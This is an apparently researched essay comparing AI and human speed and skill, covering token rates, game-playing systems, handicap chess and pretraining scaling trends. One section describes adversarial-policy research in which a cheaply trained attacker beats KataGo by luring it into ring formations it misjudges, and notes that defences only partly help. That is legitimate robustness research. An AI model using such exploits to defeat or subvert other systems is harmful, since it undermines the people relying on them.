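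Frontier models are slower, but they have sped up a lot. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports that Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which would therefore run at about 70. Cerebras stores the model's parameters in on-chip memory on wafer-sized chips, each holding 44 gigabytes, and passes each token from one chip to the next. IT之家's *最高每秒生成750个词元* (2026) reports that this is 14 times the speed of OpenAI's standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Three years after Erdil's calculation, the standard speed of a frontier model still matched his figure almost exactly, because providers still want to keep their chips busy.

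Ordinary GPUs can also run much faster when customers will pay for it. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra has a fast mode on NVIDIA chips that writes up to eight times as quickly as its standard mode. According to Lagonsin (2026) in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, the cloud company Gimlet is aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, but Lagonsin doesn't say which model this target applies to.

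Writing tokens faster speeds up a whole task by a smaller factor. When Cerebras compared the standard and fast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of office tasks, the fast version finished 5.6 times as fast. If it wrote tokens at its nominal 14 times the standard speed throughout, then writing tokens took about 88% of the standard version's time, and everything else, such as running tools, took 12%. On that assumption, even a model that wrote tokens instantly would have finished those tasks only about nine times as fast.

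### Comparing tokens with human thought

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second, although our senses take in about a billion. A skilled typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in other skilled activities.

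At about four characters per token, GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens per second would be 3,000 bits per second, or 300 times the human rate. But bits measure how unpredictable the output is, not how much thought went into it, so a program that prints random digits produces far more bits per second than any scientist. The human rate describes deliberate choices and leaves out much of what the brain does at the same time, such as keeping the body balanced.

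Someone who speaks 200 words a minute produces between 4 and 7 tokens a second, depending on how many tokens one counts per word. Taking 5 as a round figure, a model that writes 50 tokens a second is ten times as fast as a person talking, and one that writes 750 is 150 times as fast.

Whether it also thinks 150 times as fast depends on how much thinking each token represents. A chess player may see a good move at once but need a minute to explain it, while a mathematician may spend a week on a lemma that takes three lines to write down. Models often fill pages with false starts and repeated checks before they answer. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person's train of thought would take, its lead shrinks from 150 times to 15. On the other hand, a model can get a page right in one draft when a person would need several.

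A test by Cerebras shows that token speed can mislead even when comparing two AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2,500 difficult exam questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol writes 11 times as fast but finished only seven times as fast, either because it used more tokens per question or because other delays took up some of the time. The best way to compare AI with people is also to measure how long each takes to reach an answer of the same quality.

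How fast a model thinks also depends on how many tokens it needs, and models may learn to think in fewer. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern argues that their written reasoning is highly wasteful, and that developers could train them to skip unneeded branches, use a larger vocabulary, or do more of the reasoning inside the network without writing it out. He combines this with other improvements, including programming languages designed for AI, chips with higher clock speeds and models built into hardware. He thinks that together they might cut the time to write a small program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. No one has combined all these methods, and several of them would make the model less accurate.

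### Better models or faster ones

On the same hardware, a developer can usually make a model faster by making it smaller. Erdil finds that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times smaller runs about ten times faster. The NVIDIA study fits this rule fairly well. On 128 chips, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 writes 2,100 tokens per second, 2.7 times as many as the 405-billion-parameter version, which is nearly six times larger.

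The smaller model may still take longer to solve a problem. Suppose the large one needs 1,000 tokens to find a proof and the small one needs 5,000 because it makes more mistakes. The large model would finish in 1.3 seconds and the small one in 2.4. If the small model can't solve the problem at all, its speed doesn't help. For easy work, the small model is both faster and cheaper.

Spending more money can also make a model faster without reducing its quality. The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model on different hardware, and Er reports no loss of quality. A laboratory that needs one urgent answer can therefore run its best model quickly, as long as it can spare those chips from other work. The NVIDIA study shows how much other work the chips could do.

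### When copies can replace speed

The 128 chips in the study can run either a single copy of Llama 3 405B at 776 tokens per second or about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens per second each, for a total of 337,000 tokens per second. The single copy generates text 28 times faster than each of the 12,000, but running only one copy reduces the chips' total output by a factor of over 400.

The copies are often the better choice for problems whose answers are easy to check. If one copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies will find it, and a 99% chance with 500. Gwern suggests that running ten copies and picking the best answer can match a model ten times larger. This works only if something can recognise the best answer and the copies don't all make the same mistake.

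For work that has to happen in order, copies help much less. The time a project takes is

time = sequential work + (divisible work ÷ number of copies)

A project might take one copy 1,000 hours, including 100 hours of steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies would finish it in about 101 hours, while one copy running 20 times faster would finish in 50. By the same formula, the 12,000 slow copies in the NVIDIA example would beat the single fast one only if less than about 3.6% of the work must be done in sequence. This threshold ignores the time the copies spend communicating.

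Searching the literature or testing thousands of candidate molecules in simulation is easy to divide among many copies of an AI. Long derivations and negotiations are not easy to divide, because each step or reply depends on the one before. Most research contains both kinds of work, so a laboratory would probably want many copies for the broad search and a few fast ones for the steps that delay everything else.

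Companies currently have strong reasons to prefer throughput. Lian and colleagues ran a model with 32 billion parameters on eight chips, using texts of 64,000 tokens. When they made the system start every reply quickly, its total output fell from 5,130 to 2,050 tokens per second. A quick first word matters little for an agent that works unattended overnight, so its owner may well choose the extra output. The speeds that companies offer therefore reflect what customers will pay for more than what the hardware could do.

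### Defensible speed-ups

The table compares how fast models write with how fast people talk, at 5 tokens per second.

| System | Tokens per second | Compared with human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, standard service in 2026 | 50 to 70 | 10 to 14 times |
| Frontier model, fastest published speed in 2026 | up to 750 | up to 150 times |
| Large model on foreseeable hardware | 1,500 to 4,000 | 300 to 800 times |
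| Small model built into a chip | 17,000 | 3,400 times |

There is good evidence that today's best models write between 10 and 150 times as fast as people. Their speed-up is somewhat smaller on problems for which they need many more tokens than people do. It is reasonable to expect large models to reach several hundred times human speed over the next few years, since this needs only hardware that engineers are already building. A few thousand times is possible now, but only for a model much less capable than today's best. A model that runs continuously also works about four times as many hours a week as a person with a full-time job, so its lead in calendar time is larger than the table implies.

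The 10,000-fold speed-up in *If Anyone Builds It* would mean 50,000 tokens per second. A model with 126 layers would have 0.16 microseconds for each layer, about a twelfth of the time the Taalas chip takes for a much smaller layer. Physics allows this, but nobody has shown a design that would achieve it for a large model. A model that needed fewer tokens per thought could reach the same speed-up with fewer tokens per second. A million-fold speed-up would leave only 1.6 nanoseconds per layer, or two or three clock cycles, and each layer contains several multiplications that must happen one after another. A mind approaching Bostrom's speed-up of seven orders of magnitude would have to work quite differently from today's language models.

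## What games show about superhuman skill and speed

Games are the closest thing there is to controlled experiments on how much skill and speed matter. Thinking faster helps only if it leads to good decisions, and outside games it is hard to measure how good a decision was. In a game, both sides follow the same rules and one usually wins. Organisers can also limit how fast a player acts or remove some of its pieces.

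### Elo ratings and the human range

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which depend only on who beats whom. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(-d ÷ 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%. A beginner has about 800 points. Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human, had 2823 in August 2026, according to ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026). His peak of 2882 is the human record.

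Programs passed that record in 2006, when Rybka reached a rating of 2902, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't settle who is stronger. By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, and a human at the record level would score about 2% of the available points against it. CCRL's *Blitz Rating List* (2026) rates the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. Taken at face value, that rating means Carlsen would score about one point in 265 games against it.

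These margins are rough, because CCRL's ratings come from games between programs and aren't firmly tied to the human scale. Ratings also differ between CCRL's own lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, gaining about 43 Elo points a year. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year, so progress did not slow once they passed the best humans. The starting rating, 800 in 1957, comes from a diagram that cites no source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman. That period ended in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Five months later,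 DeepMind had a version that beat that one in 89 of 100 games, a gain of about 360 Elo points. For the video game StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level.

People spent those decades finding good methods and building fast enough computers. A program can learn much faster once the method exists. OpenAI spent ten months training OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2, changing its design along the way. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI then trained a second system from scratch with the final design. This took two months and a fifth of the computing, and the second system beat the first in over 98% of games.

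### How computing power becomes skill

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Each network learned by the AlphaZero method, playing only against itself and searching through possible continuations to choose better moves. Jones varied the board from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and compared the networks with a program that plays perfectly at those sizes.

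On every board, the best rating for a given amount of computing starts at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line and then flattens at perfect play. During the climb, ten times as much training adds about 500 Elo points. Twice as much adds 150, which by the Elo formula means winning about 70% of games; Jones calls it roughly two-thirds. Almost the same result comes from a very simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that winning at Hex might similarly depend on having the larger pool of strategies to pick from, but accepts that the match could be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same kind of straight line in Connect Four and Pentago.

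Steady gains in rating therefore require exponential growth in computing. If chess followed the Hex rate (an assumption for illustration), going from a beginner's rating to the human record would take about 15,000 times as much computing.

Jones also found that a program can partly make up for less training by searching more positions during play. Training ten times as much improved play as much as searching about 15 times as many positions. Faster hardware can therefore make a program more skilful as well as quicker, because it can search more positions before each move. But each network's rating levelled off as the search grew, so there is a limit to how much a program can improve by running the same network faster.

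### Limits on speed in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Many players thought the matches were unfair. One wrote in the forum thread *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* that AlphaStar had reached 1,500 actions a minute at crucial moments, at least twice what any human could manage. Professionals make a little over 300 a minute, according to Scientific American. Unlike human players, AlphaStar also didn't have to move a camera around the map.

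AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that the accuracy of each click and the share of clicks that go into combat matter as well as the number of actions. In the LessWrong discussion of that article, a former grandmaster-level player objected that skill at StarCraft consists of working out the right actions very quickly, so complaining about speed makes no sense. That is a fair point about deciding but much less so about clicking, because a professional may know exactly what each unit should do and still have hands too slow to do it.

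DeepMind then tightened the limits in consultation with Wünsch. Under the new limits, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to use a camera view. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, and it looked at the game only every 370 milliseconds on average. Playing as the Terrans, one of the game's three races, it averaged 183 effective actions a minute against 174 for humans, and its bursts of actions were slower than theirs. Wünsch, a co-author of the paper, said AlphaStar's control no longer felt superhuman.

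Under these limits, AlphaStar won 61 of its last 90 online games against people and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players. Its rating with its best race was 6,275, slightly below Wünsch's 6,336. It was as good as a professional, but it no longer swept matches against them. Lost speed may explain some of the difference, but the earlier version also had to master only one race on one map, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race when he played it.

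A cleaner experiment trained separate versions under different limits and had each play a fixed set of other AI agents.

| Limit on actions, compared with the standard one | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit barely affected the agent's performance, and removing it made the agent worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training on perfecting their control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. The experiment shows that a player can be too slow to use its judgement, and that beyond some point more speed doesn't make up for a lack of strategy. Extra speed might still help against people, because these agents had a shortened training run and never played a human.

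### OpenAI Five's reaction time

In Dota 2, where each player controls a single hero, reaction time matters more than the number of actions. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second and reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, though Berner and colleagues could not find reliable figures for professionals. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

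OpenAI Five's edge in reaction time was so small that most of its advantage probably came from judgement and coordination. Human players remarked on how precisely it could tell when a badly wounded hero could still safely attack. But it also received all the visible information at once, while a person has to click around the map to find it, and hand-written scripts made some of its decisions, such as what to buy. The match against OG allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

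OpenAI then let the public play against the system. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99.0% excluding games its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, some more than once.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Handicap games measure how much material a better player can do without. Volunteers run versions of the program Leela Chess Zero that start without a piece, a disadvantage that would normally make a strong player resign. Every move from such a position loses against a perfect opponent, so assuming perfect play gives little basis for choosing a move. Leela's developers therefore trained special networks for these games that are good at creating positions in which people make mistakes.

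| Material Leela gives up | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 out of 18 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5 out of 59 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 14 out of 34 |

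The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The program has improved since. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots, reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the program, playing without one of its knights, scored 8.5 out of 9 in blitz (very fast chess) against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players.

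Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports both rook results. In the slow games, the humans had an hour and a half each, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 of them at once on a single home graphics card. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166. No one beat it with less than 97% accuracy by a standard computer measure, and some lost with 92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

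Leela's results when giving odds depend heavily on how much time the players have. Without a rook, it performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz but about 2300 in the slow games. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess, an international master rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would be an even match at knight odds. Awonder Liang also did better with more time in his match at knight odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), he lost six and drew four of the ten blitz games, but won one and drew three of the other games.

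Giving up a queen for a knight is close to the largest handicap Leela can overcome, even in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which titled players competed for $300 by trying to outscore the bot over 30 games. Leela took more than 86% of the points in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the humans one extra second per move. Leela's performance then fell by over 100 rating points, though most of the players had also gained practice by then. In more than 400 games at the slower speed, only Xiong, who is among the world's best at blitz, finished ahead of Leela.

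Superior skill can therefore make up for a lot of missing material, but how much depends on the opponent's skill and thinking time. A fast machine would gain most in a contest where it could set the pace. If people can make it wait while they deliberate, they reduce its advantage.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception. The researchers trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but amateurs could beat the new program.

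In Go, players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The attacking program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network misjudges such rings as safe. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

Searching more positions helps KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

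KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and it learned to defeat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against three kinds of defence:

- Against the official KataGo network of May 2024, trained on hand-made examples, a new attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
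- After nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender, the last attacker won 42% at that setting. A separately trained one won 81% when the defender searched less, with under 5% of the defender's training computing.
- A network with a different internal design, a vision transformer, fell to ring attacks as well.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply, but they did not remove the weakness. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring attack, which a beginner can learn to stop after a short explanation.

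These results are good evidence that a system can be far above human level on average and still be easy to beat in some situations. They are weaker evidence that people could defeat a hostile superintelligence in this way. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, and it never changed while they practised. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw without that access in the first three years or so after KataGo's release. A system whose workings were secret and which learned from its defeats would be much harder to beat.

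### Draws and perfect play

A player that already plays perfectly can't improve its results against another perfect player. Jones's networks reached perfect play on the 9 × 9 Hex board after less than three hours of training on one graphics card. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the computing needed for perfect play by about seven, so networks can keep improving for much longer on larger boards.

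Nobody has solved chess, but draws already limit what the best programs can gain. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* gives the results of 27,000 games that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played against other strong programs. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. It was clearly the best of them, yet 62% of its games were draws. The same program would beat nearly any human nearly every time, because people make mistakes that it can exploit. In a game like chess, a rival with a slightly weaker machine could often draw, even though an unaided human could not.

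### From games to the world

The world has no fixed list of legal moves. Rule changes were a serious problem even in Dota 2, whose publisher regularly updates the game. OpenAI's engineers had to develop ways to carry over what the system had learned, and they moved the system to a new version eight days before the match with OG. Unlike a chess player, the weaker side in a real conflict can also find allies or refuse to fight, which helps explain why weak sides sometimes win wars.

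StarCraft and Dota 2 do hide information from the players, but AlphaStar was trained using some of that hidden information. During training, the part of the system that estimated how well a game was going was given what the opponent could see. Without this information, an agent's win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%. Training in the real world would not provide the same help. For example, a company learning to negotiate usually can't find out afterwards what the other side knew at each moment.

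Practice is probably the largest difference. The training speeds that Vinyals and colleagues report imply that each AlphaStar agent learned from roughly 1,100 years of play in 44 days. It also started from 971,000 recorded human games. In a smaller test, an agent with no human data reached a rating of only 149, against 1,540 for one that used the data fully. Berner and colleagues expect their method to work for any two-team contest that a computer can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Mathematics and programming come close to meeting that condition because a machine can check many answers quickly. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a foreign government or a human body, so diplomacy and drug trials don't meet it, and each real attempt can take months or years.

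## Whether more computing power keeps producing more capability

Language models get most of their knowledge from text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token in a huge body of text as well as it can. The remaining error, called the pretraining loss, falls very regularly as developers use more computing power. AI companies rely on that regularity when they build larger data centres, but the loss only measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a reliable way to tell from a drop in loss how much more intelligent the model has become.

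### What ten times the computing buys

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss. After the words "I really like", for example, the model assigns some probability to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of this probability over every token in a text. A model that always gives the correct token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6.

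In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his collaborators at OpenAI found that the loss follows a power law in computing power, parameters and training data. Ten times as much of any one of them cuts the loss by a fixed percentage, provided the other two don't hold the model back. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his collaborators at DeepMind corrected the recipe. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and did better when they increased both about equally. Their formula is

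loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because what people write next is partly unpredictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so ten times the computing pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With the paper's constants, the formula gives these losses:

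| Computing, compared with Chinchilla | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the remaining avoidable loss, so each increase brings a smaller improvement than the last. The first increase raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 14.4% to 15.5%. But these gains multiply over a text, so the larger model gives an actual page of 500 tokens a probability about 10^15 times as high as the smaller model does.

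Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses exams with a known spread of human scores to estimate roughly how much models improve with more effective compute. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher, which is the distance from an average candidate to the 84th percentile. This suggests that a tenfold increase is worth roughly one standard deviation, with a wide margin of error.

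### Effective compute

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors:

1.5 (hardware) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

One estimate multiplies three factors to get the yearly growth in effective computing, and rounds the result down to tenfold. The first is growth in computing power per dollar, which has held for about six decades. The second is growth in investment over the past decade. Together, these two account for the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. The third is greater efficiency, which each year cuts the computing developers need to reach the same performance to a third.

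Small errors in these factors compound quickly. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of six for the algorithms factor in recent models. Using six instead of three doubles the yearly growth factor and makes the total after five years 32 times larger.

The algorithms factor is the hardest to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year. A small experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggests a lower figure. They combined each year's best public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they come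 to 44 times over six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

AI companies' rate of progress may well be higher, because they have private methods and far larger models, and some improvements help large models more. Still, the experiment suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress consists of choosing better training text.

New models don't always take more computing power to train than earlier ones. OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that companies put their limited training hardware into post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, because those stages were still small and scaling them up brought large returns.

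### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and proposes the loss as a measure that companies could share. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss.)

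In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

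A scaling law predicts a curve that gradually flattens when computing power grows steadily, so this faster fall needs another explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved the problem, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used hardware that had become available in the meantime. The numbers fit this fairly well. METR's two lines imply a total fall of about 0.19 over four years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 a year, which is twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one.

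The measurements may also exaggerate the change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code. Ivanov tested 19 models with public parameters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found similar results whether he measured their loss on code or on other text. That weakens the objection about code, though OpenAI's models could differ.

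Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates. The dated chart can't be used to test a scaling law, because the recent fall could come from much larger training runs, better methods or both. The fall is good evidence that pretraining has not reached its limit, but it gives little indication of how much improvement each extra FLOP now produces.

The loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he publishes his own company's curve. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a broad measure of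 capability and GPT-4o scored 127.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Its statistical model assigns a capability to each AI and a difficulty to each benchmark. An AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, and its expected score approaches 100% as its capability rises above the difficulty and 0% as it falls below. Because many AIs have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the index can compare an old AI with a new one tested mostly on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

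Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June to about 168 by November, so the new model was about five months ahead of the trend. The lead may be smaller, because each model's score is uncertain by about three points either way and Ivanov gives a newer trend estimate of 16.6 points a year.

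The faster growth since 2024 may be a series of one-time gains. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that only OpenAI's models began improving faster that year, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Both sped up by a factor of about two. If large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached the two companies at different times, neither speed-up implies that another will follow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's report on Anthropic, which instead attributes most of the company's recent speed-up to AI's help with research.

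Progress in pretraining accounts for only part of the rise in the index. Among the models Ivanov studied, scores at the same pretraining loss still rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point trend for the best public models. OpenAI's loss also fell sharply in 2026 without a matching jump in the index. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that this skill can improve separately from the loss.

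### Linear, exponential or flat

A steady gain of 14 points a year is linear on that scale but can be curved on another. Chess ratings are a clear example because the Elo formula converts exactly between three ways of describing the same advantage over a fixed opponent.

| Rating lead | Points won for each point lost | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |
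| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

A chess program whose rating rises 400 points every few years is improving linearly by rating, exponentially by its ratio of points won to points lost, and hardly at all by its share of points won. All three descriptions are correct, but none determines how much the program's skill would be worth outside chess.

Genewein and colleagues accept that exponential growth in effective compute could make capability grow linearly, exponentially, or anywhere in between. Researchers who model AI progress often avoid this uncertainty by tracking efficiency, the amount of work a system does per unit of computing. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

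A model also can't score more than 100% on a benchmark. Once several models get nearly everything right, the test can't rank them, and someone has to write a harder one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Tests are especially hard to write when no person can solve the problems or check the answers.

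Comparing models with people also stops being useful once the models are far enough ahead. If Redwood Research's conversion held and effective compute grew tenfold a year, a model that started at the human average would be seven standard deviations above it after seven years. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 780 billion is that far above average, and fewer people than that have ever lived. Nobody could say what such a score meant, because there would be no one to compare the model with.

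The early part of a curve also reveals little about where it will level off. Ord gives the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling:

growth rate = k × A × (1 − A ÷ K)

In a logistic model of growth, capability at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% slower than it would with no ceiling. Measurements of AI progress are too noisy to detect such a small difference. The data so far would look almost the same whether the ceiling were a hundred times or a million times above today's level.

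Pretraining loss has a floor, but nobody knows what a model near it could do. When OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Predicting text perfectly could require more than human ability. For example, someone can write down a table of experimental results in a few minutes, but predicting those results before the experiment could require a better scientific theory than anyone has.

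### Text, power, money and time

Under the 2022 recipe, developers must double the training text each time they quadruple the computing, which takes about a year at the recent rate. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated that year that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens. If training text doubles every year, a model would need the whole stock by about 2028. Even if the stock is three times as large as estimated, that date would be only about a year and a half later.

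Electricity supply allows a few more years of growth at the current pace. The largest data centres have been doubling their power capacity every ten months. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would reach about 500 gigawatts in seven and a half years, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. Funding limits growth over a similar period. If spending keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the cost of a training run will rise from $1 billion today to about $100 billion in five years and $1.5 trillion in eight. Chip production also has to grow, and new chip factories take years to build.

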